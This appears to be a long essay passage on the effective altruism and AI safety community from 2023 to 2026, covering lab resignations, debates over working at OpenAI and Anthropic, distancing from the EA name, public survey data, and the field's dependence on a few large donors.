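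Several readers objected that the advice came from an employee of OpenAI, which was trying to build the most powerful technology in history and would benefit if safety advocates had less influence. Ngo added a statement that he worked there and that OpenAI had not reviewed the post. He also added that AI companies are strongly power-seeking too, but said people already knew this. His employer's interest is a reason to examine his argument closely, but it does not make the backlash less real. According to the podcast Manifold, Ngo has since resigned from OpenAI.

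Other critics thought Ngo had defined the group poorly, since "AI safety" covers academics such as Yoshua Bengio as well as the Berkeley organisations, and MIRI and Lightcone differ a great deal from Open Philanthropy. One commenter asked whether going to a networking event counted as seeking power. Ngo replied that one event did not, but that taking every chance to pitch oneself to the most powerful people available did. Another reader wanted a proper comparison with movements such as climate activism. Ngo had claimed that AI safety sought power more than similar causes do, and had given reasons to expect this but no measurements.

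One commenter had a more basic disagreement about what would work. They doubted that legitimacy and competent officials would help much, and expected that success would need something close to "our" people in power. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain without such control will find Ngo's advice hopeless. People who think the danger is lower, or who expect governments to respond to it, risk less by cooperating.

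A later reviewer on LessWrong scored the post at zero, accepting Ngo's facts but arguing that American politics makes nearly every prominent issue partisan, so AI safety would face polarisation however cooperatively its advocates behaved. The same question came up in May 2026 in the comments on abrahamrowe's *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (2026), a post by a member of the movement who feared that money and closeness to power were corrupting it again. Rohin Shah suspected that AI safety had political opponents largely because the community had sought influence so intensely. Mike Levine thought the opponents would say anything that might help them win. Those opponents had taken money from Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and then accused a political candidate of being too close to the company.

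Shah agreed that the opponents were acting in bad faith, but asked why they targeted effective altruists and largely ignored AI ethics researchers. He also asked why SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the most powerful models, had caused such a fight when people barely discussed other bills that would have burdened small companies more. This pattern supports Ngo's view that opponents react to organised power, but it doesn't show that the community would do better with less power. A group without influence might escape attack only because it poses no obstacle.

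### OpenAI's departures and the job board

The community had also sought influence by sending its members to work at the labs. That approach came under strain in May 2024, when Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling AI smarter than people, resigned and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had promised Leike's team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. An EA Forum commenter had already pointed out that the computing power used for training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power would be less than 0.1 per cent of its total in 2027.

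The same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or else lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit over safety, had refused to sign. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision, and OpenAI then released most former employees from their promises. The news weakened an important argument for working at a lab, that insiders could warn everyone else if things went wrong. It also meant that former employees' earlier silence was poor evidence that they had no complaints.

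That July, Raymond Arnold of Lightcone asked 80,000 Hours to take OpenAI's vacancies off its job board. Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety, but that a listing was not an endorsement of the employer. 80,000 Hours had already cut its OpenAI listings to jobs directly in safety or information security, and it kept those.

Barnes's distinction is reasonable if a safety researcher can do good work at a company whose direction they oppose. Arnold could answer that seeing a job on a trusted site somewhat reassures candidates, whatever the site's policy is. Both positions depend on how much a new safety employee can change at a company that has disappointed its previous ones, and neither side could easily establish that.

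### The case for joining Anthropic

By late 2025, much of this argument had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, which had hired many people from the community. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was joining them to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model, Claude, should think and behave. His post is the fullest published case for safety-minded people working at a frontier lab, partly because he also set out many of the objections.

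The first was that Anthropic might do more harm than good by intensifying the race. Carlsmith felt worse about a world without Anthropic than about the present one, because he thought the company was unusually likely to do useful things that only a frontier lab can do, such as setting good standards for testing and sharing credible evidence of danger. He was less sure of this than he wanted to be. But he also thought a person could do good inside a harmful company, so the answer did not settle whether he should join.

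Some advocates want to focus on slowing or stopping AI development, and think the labs are the wrong place to do that because they have strong reasons to resist. Carlsmith agreed that restraint was extremely important, but replied that a pause mostly gives people time to learn how to make AI safe, so somebody has to do that research. He added that labs can help restraint by supporting regulation. His answer was weaker on the complaint that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the field's talent. He acknowledged that this could lead to groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise the company, and said he was mostly "biting the bullet".

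He took further precautions to protect his independence. Anthropic would have to approve what he published about his work there, but he could write freely on everything else as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He planned to manage his finances so that neither leaving nor a fall in Anthropic's shares would cause him hardship. If he could no longer write publicly as much as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to quit. These are sensible safeguards against pressure from the company, but they do less about the slower risk, which he also raised, that his colleagues would change his views without his noticing.

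Commenters on abrahamrowe's post disagreed about how often labs corrupt people. Ben West said he knew of few such cases. He thought most of those who moved into building more capable models had been comfortable with that work from the start, and one had realised during a safety fellowship that they did not share the others' fear of extinction. Another commenter, calebp, replied that intelligent people who had been corrupted would still give thoughtful reasons for what they did, and that West was therefore asking for evidence that would rarely exist.

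When people told West they regretted having worked on capabilities, the reason they gave most often was that they had known they disagreed with their leaders but "thought leaving would be even worse". If he is right, whether people have somewhere else to go matters more than how well they can spot a bad employer.

Carlsmith had expressed confidence in Anthropic months earlier, but by May 2026 the company had removed what a headline in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* called "a Core Safety Commitment".

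Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, defended the change, and Habryka argued against it on LessWrong. Nick Laing, a forum member who works in global health in Uganda, found Habryka more convincing. In a comment on abrahamrowe's post, he wrote that Anthropic had replaced a solid plan that had clear red lines with a vague and practically useless one. He thought Karnofsky's argument was weaker than usual, and pointed out that Karnofsky's wife was one of the company's owners.

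Laing wanted readers to consider Karnofsky's reasons but to give somewhat less weight to people with money or power at stake. That is fair, and Habryka had his own position to defend, since he had publicly doubted Anthropic's strategy since 2023. Whatever the merits of the new policy, the change weakens the argument that a careful lab will bind itself and set an example. Outsiders now had one fewer fixed promise to check Anthropic's leaders against. The change does less to weaken Carlsmith's claim that an individual can still do good there.

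### The resignations of autumn 2026

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning too. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly as they tried to beat each other. A week later, the Center for AI Safety credited the resignation, in a headline in its *AI Safety Newsletter*, with drawing public attention to AI risk.

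Leike's 2024 post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million, and Coxon's passed 100 million within days. According to Fortune, the argument had hardly changed, but the public had become more willing to hear it. People who consider resigning to warn the world therefore cannot assume that it will listen, since Coxon's post drew at least 16 times as many views as Leike's with much the same message.

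Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that some critics say the labs exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours them. That theory fits Coxon poorly, since he told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity was due to vest. This makes his sincerity more credible, although it doesn't show that he was right about the risk.

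Two people who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger, who had urged effective altruists in 2022 to condemn fraud, now led the company's alignment research. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Fortune (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, who led another safety team at Anthropic, confirmed that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

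Their replies support the case for staying by showing that senior employees could speak publicly against the company's interests and be believed partly because of their jobs. But they also make staying harder to justify, because Hubinger, whom Carlsmith had named among the people doing good at Anthropic, did not think after years of that work that the company was clearly on track to solve the problem.

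Benton explained his own departure three days after Coxon's, in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He described former colleagues who felt trapped, believing that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped and that they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. He was joining METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. He thought even holding progress at its current pace could be a win, but companies that agreed to restrain themselves together would risk breaking antitrust law. He also doubted that politicians would act while nobody outside the labs could see what was happening inside them. He wanted the companies to disclose more about their progress, report accidents and near misses, and submit to independent assessment.

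Benton's move addresses the worry about replacement better than simply resigning does, because he was taking what he knew to a body that could use it to check his old employer. He also had somewhere else to go, which West thought people at labs lacked. But such a move works only for people these bodies can afford to hire, and only as long as the labs let outsiders in or the law compels them to.

Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern deep learning, made the broadest appeal. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing research he loved. He now thought safety teams were failing to slow a dangerous race, partly because their work sometimes conflicted with shipping the next model. He rejected the argument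 that each company, or the United States, has to win the race because the others would be worse. In his view, none of them is prepared to safely build the AI they are racing to develop.

Bengio quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. He said he was not judging people who stayed, and conceded that they had "real reasons", above all access to far more information and resources than the public has. He was also recruiting for his non-profit, LawZero, which tries to build AI that is safe by design. It had just received commitments of more than $200 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, but he wrote that it lacked time and people.

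Bengio and Carlsmith both think that the danger is grave, that AI development needs restraint, and that somebody has to do technical safety research. They disagree about whether a lab is a good place to do it. Carlsmith judged one job by what he could add to it, while Bengio asked what happens when thousands of capable people reason the same way and together keep the race going. Carlsmith's reasoning would be the better guide if the labs could easily replace everyone who left. It is much weaker if safety staff give the companies skill and credibility that they would struggle to find elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's critics had made a similar point about its endorsement of OpenAI in 2017.

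The people who stayed kept arguing inside the companies. In late November, Axios spoke to more than two dozen people who knew of the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, many employees no longer believed that their most capable models were safe to release. Some proposals would keep future models for internal use only, and the debate extended to whether the companies should train new ones at all. Keeping models internal would spare the public some risks, but outsiders would find it even harder to learn what the most advanced models could do, and the employees who had stayed would be almost the only people able to raise an alarm.

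## Distance from the effective altruism name and the defence of its record

Safety researchers who changed jobs in these years also had to decide whether to keep calling themselves effective altruists. The name covered people who bought malaria nets, campaigned against cages for hens or studied AI, so a scandal among a few of them could discredit the rest. The FTX collapse linked the name to theft, and a year later the story that effective altruists had plotted Altman's dismissal linked it to a failed coup, especially in the technology industry.

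Many people kept their beliefs and friends but began to describe themselves as "EA-adjacent". A commenter on *EA adjacency as FTX trauma*, a forum post about the habit, compared them to a liberal Episcopalian talking to someone who has only met Mormons, where saying "I'm a Christian" would be true but misleading. The commenter wondered whether people would acknowledge their ties to EA more readily if they could name the part of it they belonged to.

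### A separate field for AI safety

In a September 2023 essay, Ryan Carey blamed the effective altruism (EA) movement for part of the FTX fraud and proposed that AI safety recruit under its own name. He noticed that most people who wanted to grow EA hoped to reduce existential risk by doing so, and was surprised that this should require introducing people to moral philosophy and global health first. They told him that EA was unusually good at persuading people to work on the problem, that AI risk sounded too strange to raise directly, and that they could trust people who came to it through EA.

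Carey thought FTX had weakened the arguments about persuasion and trust. A recruiter who mentioned EA now risked a conversation about one of the largest frauds in history, and an interest in EA was weaker evidence of a person's honesty than it had been. AI risk had also become easier to discuss, thanks to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Ord's *The Precipice* and the progress of AI itself. People in policy also worried that a larger EA movement made them more likely to be linked to it.

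Carey did not want to close EA down. He imagined a set of overlapping professional fields, such as AI safety, biosecurity and philanthropy, whose leaders would know one another and apply to the same funders but share no brand, student chapters or identity. He argued that mid-sized companies rarely produce cults because they have rules about conflicts of interest and sleeping with subordinates, whereas movements rely on social pressure and attract impressionable young idealists. This comparison is too favourable to companies, since FTX was one, though Carey counted it among the projects that had exploited the movement's goals.

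David Moss, who ran surveys of the movement at Rethink Priorities, doubted that alternatives to EA would do better. He thought FTX might have hurt longtermist work at least as much as it hurt EA, and that AI safety had its own weaknesses. If a newly named field kept the same leaders, funders and topics, outsiders might see it as EA under another name and feel deceived. He also thought it would be harder to maintain a good culture across separate fields, and that a community built around one cause might lack EA's open concern with virtues such as honesty.

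Carey had already conceded some of this. He thought that simply renaming EA would be deceptive, and he expected an AI safety community founded by effective altruists to inherit many of their problems. Anyone who believes that AI could kill everybody can use that belief to justify reckless acts, and he thought some crimes, such as attacks on AI researchers, might become more likely. He still hoped that a fresh start would let people reset their habits. One commenter replied that EA funders had helped push bad actors out of the animal rights movement by requiring charities to adopt proper staff policies. The commenter thought that alternatives to EA looked better mainly because they were imaginary.

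Much of the separation happened anyway. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025) described AI safety as a field with its own institutions and momentum, and noted that AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups at universities. Carey had predicted roughly this, but MacAskill connected it to the speed of AI progress and mentioned that some employers were offering new technical safety researchers about $1 million a year, including shares. Those reasons could draw students to AI safety groups whether or not they had heard of FTX.

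### What the public knew

Carey had written of EA's "reputational collapse", and several readers asked for his evidence. He cited the mood among people around him and surveys of insiders. The few outsiders who brought up FTX in interviews thought worse of EA by about 1.5 standard deviations, though he stressed that this figure was very uncertain. He also expected the damage to spread as the trial, a book by Michael Lewis and as many as nine screen adaptations reached the public. Another commenter recalled that public interest in Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company, had surged only years after its exposure.

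Jamie E and Moss (2025) tested this in *Wave 2 of Pulse*, a survey of about 5,600 American adults, weighted to match the population. Many people claim to recognise any plausible phrase, and 8 per cent said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had invented. The researchers therefore asked people who claimed to understand effective altruism to explain it.

| Share of American adults who | July to September 2024 | February to April 2025 |
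|---|---|---|
| Said they had heard of EA | 12% | 12% |
| Showed at least a loose understanding of it | 2% | 1–2% |
| Had heard of FTX | 19% | 16% |
| Had heard of Bankman-Fried | 22% | 20% |
| Had heard of OpenAI | 55% | 62% |

Far more Americans had heard of FTX than of effective altruism (EA), and by 2025 they were beginning to forget FTX. So far, the story has not followed the pattern of Theranos. Among people who knew what EA was, 65 to 70 per cent viewed it favourably and 20 to 28 per cent unfavourably. In *Pulse 2024*, the first survey, 51 per cent of those who passed the stricter test of knowledge had viewed it favourably and 38 per cent unfavourably. The improvement may be due to chance, because only 1 to 2 per cent of the sample, about 50 to 110 people, knew what EA was.

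Those who knew of both EA and FTX rated EA at 4.4 on average, against 5.6 among those who knew only of EA. Jamie E pointed out that some of the critics may have heard of EA only because of FTX, so the lower rating does not necessarily mean that news of the fraud changed people's minds. Among people who had never heard of EA, 57 per cent responded favourably to a short description of it and 7 per cent unfavourably, a slightly less favourable result than the year before.

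These results are evidence against a collapse in effective altruism's reputation among the general public. They are much weaker evidence about the officials, engineers and journalists who matter most to people working on AI, and who are far more likely to have followed both crises.

### Alexander's defence

The most widely shared defence of the movement, Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, appeared on the blog Astral Codex Ten a week after Altman's return. Alexander complained that critics of every kind agreed only that effective altruists had endorsed Bankman-Fried and bungled a boardroom coup. He set out what else they had done in about ten years and explained most of his figures in footnotes.

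| Claim | How Alexander reached it |
|---|---|
| About 200,000 lives saved, mostly from malaria | 185,000 deaths that the Against Malaria Foundation says it has prevented, plus an estimate for a second charity at $5,000 a life, rounded |
| 25 million parasite infections treated | About $50 million in grants at $1 a child, with half taken off for overheads |
| 400 million hens out of cages | Half of a total of 800 million, because some of the groups involved were not part of EA |
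| A few hundred kidneys donated | 5 to 10 per cent of about 5,000 American donations to strangers, which he called a wild guess |

His equally ambitious list for AI included founding the field of AI safety, developing reinforcement learning from human feedback, helping to found Anthropic, and persuading OpenAI to promise a fifth of its resources to controlling future superintelligence. He also listed, with some irony, majority control of OpenAI "for one wild weekend".

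Alexander then compared the lives EA charities were saving, about 50,000 a year, with deaths from causes that Americans notice. Ending gun deaths in the United States, curing melanoma and AIDS there, and preventing an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 would together save 44,000. He thought the scandals were bad but minor by comparison, writing that "I'm not sure they cancel out the effect of saving one life".

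The malaria figure is the firmest part of Alexander's case, since donors guided by the charity evaluator GiveWell supplied about $90 million of the Against Malaria Foundation's $100 million a year. Even if one blames EA for all of the roughly $10 billion that Carey counted as stolen, the loss comes to $50,000 for each life saved, and many people would value a life at more than that. Saving lives would not justify taking customers' money, and Alexander did not suggest that it would. His total supports the claim that the movement has done a great deal of good, but donors can't use it to judge whether the leaders who trusted Bankman-Fried deserve to be trusted again.

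A commenter called elifland raised a harder objection under the EA Forum's link to Alexander's post. Most of the movement's leaders and its most committed members think existential risks matter more than anything else, and many put AI first. By their own values, EA's record depends mainly on whether it has made a catastrophe more or less likely, which a count of lives saved from malaria can't show. Elifland agreed that EA had done some very good things but did not think Alexander had shown that its overall effect was good. Elifland later noted that Alexander had admitted a mistake, which answered part of the criticism.

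This objection applies most strongly to the AI entries. Alexander counted human feedback and Anthropic as achievements, but eight months earlier Habryka had named both among the things that might have sped up a dangerous race. Readers who agree with Habryka would count them as harms. The board seats had already been lost when Alexander wrote, and OpenAI's promise of resources looks worse in hindsight.

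The writer Freddie deBoer made a different criticism, calling EA "a shell game". He argued that its stated aim, to do good as effectively as possible, is so general that everyone who sincerely tries to do good shares it. Alexander had already answered a related charge, that global health is a respectable front for stranger ideas about AI. He replied that movements are coalitions, and that the few people willing to act on deaths from neglected diseases tend also to worry about the next pandemic or superintelligence. Robinson's career gives this some support.

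### What the organisations decided

After becoming chief executive of CEA, Robinson (2024) announced in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA* that it would keep promoting a way of thinking above any single cause, and wrote that "EA is not AI safety". According to the copy of CEA's strategy on Longterm Wiki, the board had been open to other directions during its search for a chief executive, but CEA decided against winding down, breaking up, changing its name or becoming an AI organisation.

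He argued that many people ask how to do more good with their money or careers before they care about any particular problem, and that a community built on that question can change direction as the world changes. He was an example himself, because a friend had tried for years to interest him in AI safety, which he saw as a delusion of privileged men in technology. He changed his mind only after long conversations with effective altruists who shared his values, many of them vegans who gave away a tenth of their income.

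Robinson conceded that a shared name spreads the damage from a scandal and that there was a reasonable case for splitting EA up. He also did not expect CEA to treat all causes equally. At CEA's main conferences in 2023, a third of the main-stage sessions covered no particular cause, and 64 per cent of the rest covered existential risk.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) adopted its strategy of growth because the movement needed to recover after the FTX collapse, according to *Building sustainable momentum*, its report on 2025. The number of people using its programmes rose by 20 to 25 per cent that year, against a target of 7.5 to 10 per cent. Repairing effective altruism's reputation was harder. CEA had wanted seven communications staff by the end of the year but had three, partly because the damaged reputation made some candidates nervous.

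80,000 Hours gave different reasons for its decision in March 2025 to concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, wrote that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and that there was limited time to influence it before laws and norms were fixed. The organisation had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. It still used EA values to set its priorities. It kept its older advice online but produced little new material on subjects unrelated to AGI.

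That explanation does not concern EA's reputation. Some of the strongest objections came from people who wanted 80,000 Hours to keep serving the whole movement. One reader, Rockwell, would have preferred a sister organisation for AGI, arguing that no small project could soon replace a careers service with 13 years of experience and public trust. Another, who worked on AI full-time, cited a survey in which about 30 per cent of effective altruists said they would not have joined if the movement had not focused on their favourite cause. Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours replied that its website did not convey how urgent its staff thought AI was, and that they had to decide how to use the people and site they already had.

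Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that outsiders still thought of the organisation as the staff of Good Ventures, although it now worked with many donors, and that people confused it with better-known organisations. One joint fund, against lead poisoning, had raised more than $125 million from a dozen partners. These are ordinary reasons for a new name, and the growth of the joint funds makes them believable. A wish to escape old associations may also have contributed, but there is no public evidence that it did.

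MacAskill thought that EA had adopted a "PR mentality" after FTX, considering what was good for the brand before what was true. In his view this had failed even as public relations, because debate on the EA Forum had declined and more people now thought of EA as a "legacy movement". He also thought that the FTX fraud, the technology industry's backlash over Altman's dismissal and the fight over SB 1047 had ended any hope that almost everyone would like EA. He found this liberating, because another controversy would do little further harm.

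He wanted EA to take on the neglected problems of a world with AGI rather than fade away or retreat to global health and animal welfare. These problems included whether AI systems can be harmed, how they should behave, and whether a small group could use them to seize power. He suggested giving these newer subjects perhaps 30 per cent of introductory courses. He agreed with putting principles first but feared that people used the phrase as an excuse to keep the same causes.

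CEA's figures are compatible with MacAskill's complaint, because a movement can attract more people while its best thinkers publish elsewhere. CEA also reported higher morale and more members willing to speak up for EA in public. But it admitted that its brand work had not yet produced results outside the community.

### Anthropic and the "outdated term"

In March 2025 *Wired* asked Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, about effective altruism. She said she was "not the expert" on it, did not identify with "that terminology", and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that the movement was "not a theme of the organization or anything".

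A dismayed forum member, burner2 (2025), listed the connections in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, a title that borrows the OpenAI board's phrase about Altman. Dario Amodei and Askell were the 43rd and 67th people to sign Giving What We Can's pledge. The trust with some power over Anthropic then had three members: a former managing director of GiveWell, the head of a charity that GiveWell had long supported, and Robinson. EA's largest donors had also been early investors in Anthropic. Burner2 had no objection to anyone leaving EA, but thought the leaders could have said that many people at Anthropic "are motivated by EA principles". Burner2 thought they were being evasive about facts that anybody could check, and so trusted them less to be honest when more was at stake.

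Nick Laing added the page that Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky had made for their 2017 wedding. The couple wrote there, "We are both excited about effective altruism", and asked guests to give to charities that GiveWell recommended. Ben West thought it was unfair to use a wedding page against someone. Jason disagreed, arguing that hundreds of guests could read it and that the public has a legitimate interest in what the head of an AI company thinks of EA.

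Lorenzo Buonanno gave the fullest defence. He argued that the pledges were more than ten years old and that wanting to do good does not make someone a member of a particular community. He said a lapsed Catholic whose company had some Catholic investors and staff could honestly say that it was not a Catholic company. Burner2 replied that an accurate statement can still mislead, because a reader who knew nothing else would picture a firm like Google, with an occasional effective altruist on staff.

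Buonanno's argument works well for Daniela Amodei's account of her own identity, which only she can settle, but less well for Askell's description of the company. An Anthropic employee who identified as an effective altruist called the quotations "a pretty misleading picture of Anthropic when taken in isolation". The employee also thought critics were being uncharitable about how hard it is to talk to a journalist who may be looking for hypocrisy. Burner2's guess that the company had decided to distance itself from EA is plausible, but two remarks in one article are not enough to establish it.

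People also disagreed about whether keeping a distance from EA helped. One commenter claimed that hardly anybody cared about EA except its members and a few hostile critics, so evasion only made the critics look right. Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety, replied that many people in Silicon Valley did think badly of EA, because of Bankman-Fried and because they wrongly believed that the OpenAI board had acted on its behalf. Marcus Abramovitch saw a tragedy of the commons, in which each respected person who drops the label avoids some embarrassment but leaves those who keep it with fewer admirable people to point to.

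Jason was surprised only that others were surprised. He argued that executives of large companies nearly always talk this way, and that FTX should have taught people that an EA background gives only weak protection against the influence of money and power. Lukas Gloor thought this was too pessimistic, because refusing to trust anyone with power would mean giving up on ambitious projects, but he too lost some faith in the integrity of Anthropic's leaders.

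### Old and new accounts of the past

Organisations have also changed how they describe themselves. When MacAskill condemned the fraud in 2022, he cited CEA's guiding principles, which included integrity. Robinson's 2024 statement names four core principles: caring about the scale of a benefit, seeking the truth, helping people impartially, and recognising trade-offs. It omits integrity, the principle that leaders had relied on to show that Bankman-Fried had betrayed the movement. The omission doesn't suggest that Robinson cared less about integrity, because he was describing how effective altruists choose what to work on and had asked for more integrity on Effective Ventures' boards.

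Robinson also wrote that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had historically put principles first, and *Stewardship*, its strategy for 2025 and 2026, calls the policy "a doubling down on the status quo". But when he asked longer-serving staff what putting principles first had meant, they disagreed. CEA's practice was continuous in that it never became an AI organisation, but it seems to have set out a clear doctrine only later.

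Open Philanthropy's accounts differ more in what they disclose. Its 2017 write-up of the OpenAI grant disclosed who Karnofsky's fiancée and housemates were. The 2025 history says that the organisation once published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but that such "radical transparency didn't scale well". That history starts with Good Ventures and does not mention effective altruism, OpenAI or GiveWell, although GiveWell's own page, updated a month later, says that Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures. The history is a short article about a new name and need not cover any of this, but a donor who read only that article would not learn that the organisation had been the effective altruism movement's largest funder.

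## Dependence on a few donors and the expected Anthropic money

The collapse of FTX left AI safety with one very large funder, Open Philanthropy, and with more people than the remaining money could support. A forum member later recalled that in 2022 the funding for the field had seemed to double, and that many people quit their jobs to start AI safety organisations, including well-paid jobs they had taken in order to donate. Within months funding fell back to about its old level, but more people were competing for it. The member guessed that perhaps hundreds had made career decisions that were hard to reverse. The estate also demanded repayment from groups that had already spent FTX money, including Lightcone.

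After FTX collapsed, leading funders and grantees agreed that the field needed more donors. Nineteen months after the bankruptcy, it still relied heavily on one donor, and that donor was pulling out of some areas.

### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, would not expand into new ones. It put the cuts at less than 5 per cent of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a forum post from later that year, noted that neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy had published a list of what they were dropping. One answer described the effect on Rethink Priorities, which had relied on Good Ventures to fund much of its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Another foundation, the Navigation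 Fund, agreed to support Rethink Priorities' insect research through 2026, but the organisation's other projects in these areas had no secure funding.

In *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, apologised to grantees for the surprise and wrote that such heavy reliance on one funder was "a structural risk". Moskovitz told readers in the comments that money was not his main constraint. Every area he funded also took energy and attention, and he found these harder to give to work that did not convince him. After long thought, he was still not persuaded to fund insect welfare as well as work on chickens, cows and pigs, and he preferred to let somebody who felt strongly about it "take the wheel".

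Moskovitz was entitled to make this decision about his own fortune. But a grantee doing excellent work could still lose most of its income because one man lacked conviction about its subject, and few other donors were large enough to replace that funding.

Habryka replied that he had spent years trying to bring in other donors. He had worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, and on Lightspeed Grants, a system that other donors could have used. By his account, Open Philanthropy refused to pay for this work and repeatedly discouraged him from it. One reader thought Tallinn was the natural person to pay, since a programme funded by Open Philanthropy would hardly be independent of it. Habryka answered that he had wanted help with development and running costs, and that other donors would have funded the grants.

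Moskovitz mostly agreed with Habryka and was sorry if Open Philanthropy's staff had dissuaded him. He accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time. He wrote that when FTX appeared, "it felt like plurality was happening", and that once it was gone he became fixated on finding other donors. He was no longer sure more would come, and suspected that his own expansion into so many areas had made the movement less appealing to them.

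Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, saw the effects of this dependence while helping SFF choose its grants. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (2024; republished by 80,000 Hours in January 2025), he estimated that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, and said that even organisations in good standing often got 80 per cent of their funding from it. He also reported that Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, outreach to high schools, work on the possible moral standing of AI systems, and the rationalist community, including LessWrong, Lightcone, CFAR and MIRI.

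Todd guessed that groups in the excluded or underfunded categories could reach only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money, and that they had to meet a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups did. If Good Ventures supplied only a little over half of the total, those groups should have been able to reach almost half. Either its real share was closer to three-quarters or other donors were avoiding the same groups. SFF gave out more than $19 million in that round, above its target of $5 million to $15 million, and still could not fill the gaps.

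Coefficient Giving, the main funder, has since made a similar point. It tells prospective donors that the AI safety grants it recommends to them are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones. It has a reason to estimate generously, since it wants to attract donors, but the claim also amounts to an admission that relying on one foundation leaves good work unfunded.

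In October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed course and was again willing to consider work on the moral standing of AI systems, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas. Its announcement did not mention the rationalist organisations. By then Open Philanthropy had found more than 20 other philanthropists interested in its recommendations on AI risk, but each gave far less than it did.

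### The conversation resumes

The most likely source of new donors was now Anthropic, whose early staff held shares that had risen enormously in value. In December 2025, amid rumours that the company would soon go public, jenn (2025), in *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, asked the movement to resume a debate about how plentiful money affects a community that relies on trust. Posts in spring 2022 had only begun that debate, and it lapsed when FTX failed. jenn thought that the movement's bad habits had survived the collapse and that new money might make them much worse.

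People disagreed about how much money to expect. jenn pictured dozens of software engineers, or perhaps a few hundred, each giving between several hundred thousand and a few million dollars a year. Austin Chen, who runs the grantmaking platform Manifund, expected far more. He took a valuation of $350 billion and assumed employees held 6 per cent of Anthropic. That came to $21 billion, or $7 million for each of about 3,000 people, and Chen thought it might amount to "10 new OpenPhils in the next 2-6 years".

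Chen's figure was the top of a plausible range, even on the assumptions of a sceptical reader who objected that it was far too high. The reader supposed that people sympathetic to effective altruism owned half of those shares and gave half of their wealth to its causes. That would come to $5.25 billion, roughly what Open Philanthropy spends in five years. But the calculation left out Chen's point that Anthropic would add three dollars for each dollar that early employees gave. If all the gifts earned that match, the total would be $21 billion. Spread over six years, that is three and a half times Open Philanthropy's annual budget each year, and over two years it is ten times.

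The sceptic's better argument was that a careful new donor would probably keep control of their own giving, as Moskovitz and Tallinn had, instead of handing millions to the movement's funds, as Bankman-Fried had. The sceptic offered to bet $10 that three things would not all happen by the end of 2026: a successful listing worth at least $200 billion, more than $100 million in new gifts from Anthropic employees to funds run by effective altruists, and a finding that jenn's post had reduced corruption. The listing has happened, but the gifts look unlikely to arrive in time because most employees cannot yet give away most of their shares.

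Another reader wished the movement had saved FTX's money for later, as some economists in the movement recommend. This would not have helped, because the estate could recover unspent grants most easily.

### What the founders' pledges are worth

In spring 2026 a forum writer who was setting up an advice service for AI safety donors discussed the largest fortunes, those of Anthropic's seven co-founders. Each had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Each owned about 1.8 per cent of the company, which made 12.6 per cent together. At the $380 billion valuation that investors had agreed in February, their combined stake was worth $47.9 billion and the pledges about $38 billion. One reader pointed to a speculative market that already valued Anthropic at $850 billion, which would make the pledges worth about $86 billion.

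The writer compared this with Coefficient Giving's grants for technical AI safety research, which totaled about $40 million in 2024 and $140 million in 2025. At the 2025 rate, $38 billion would last more than 270 years.

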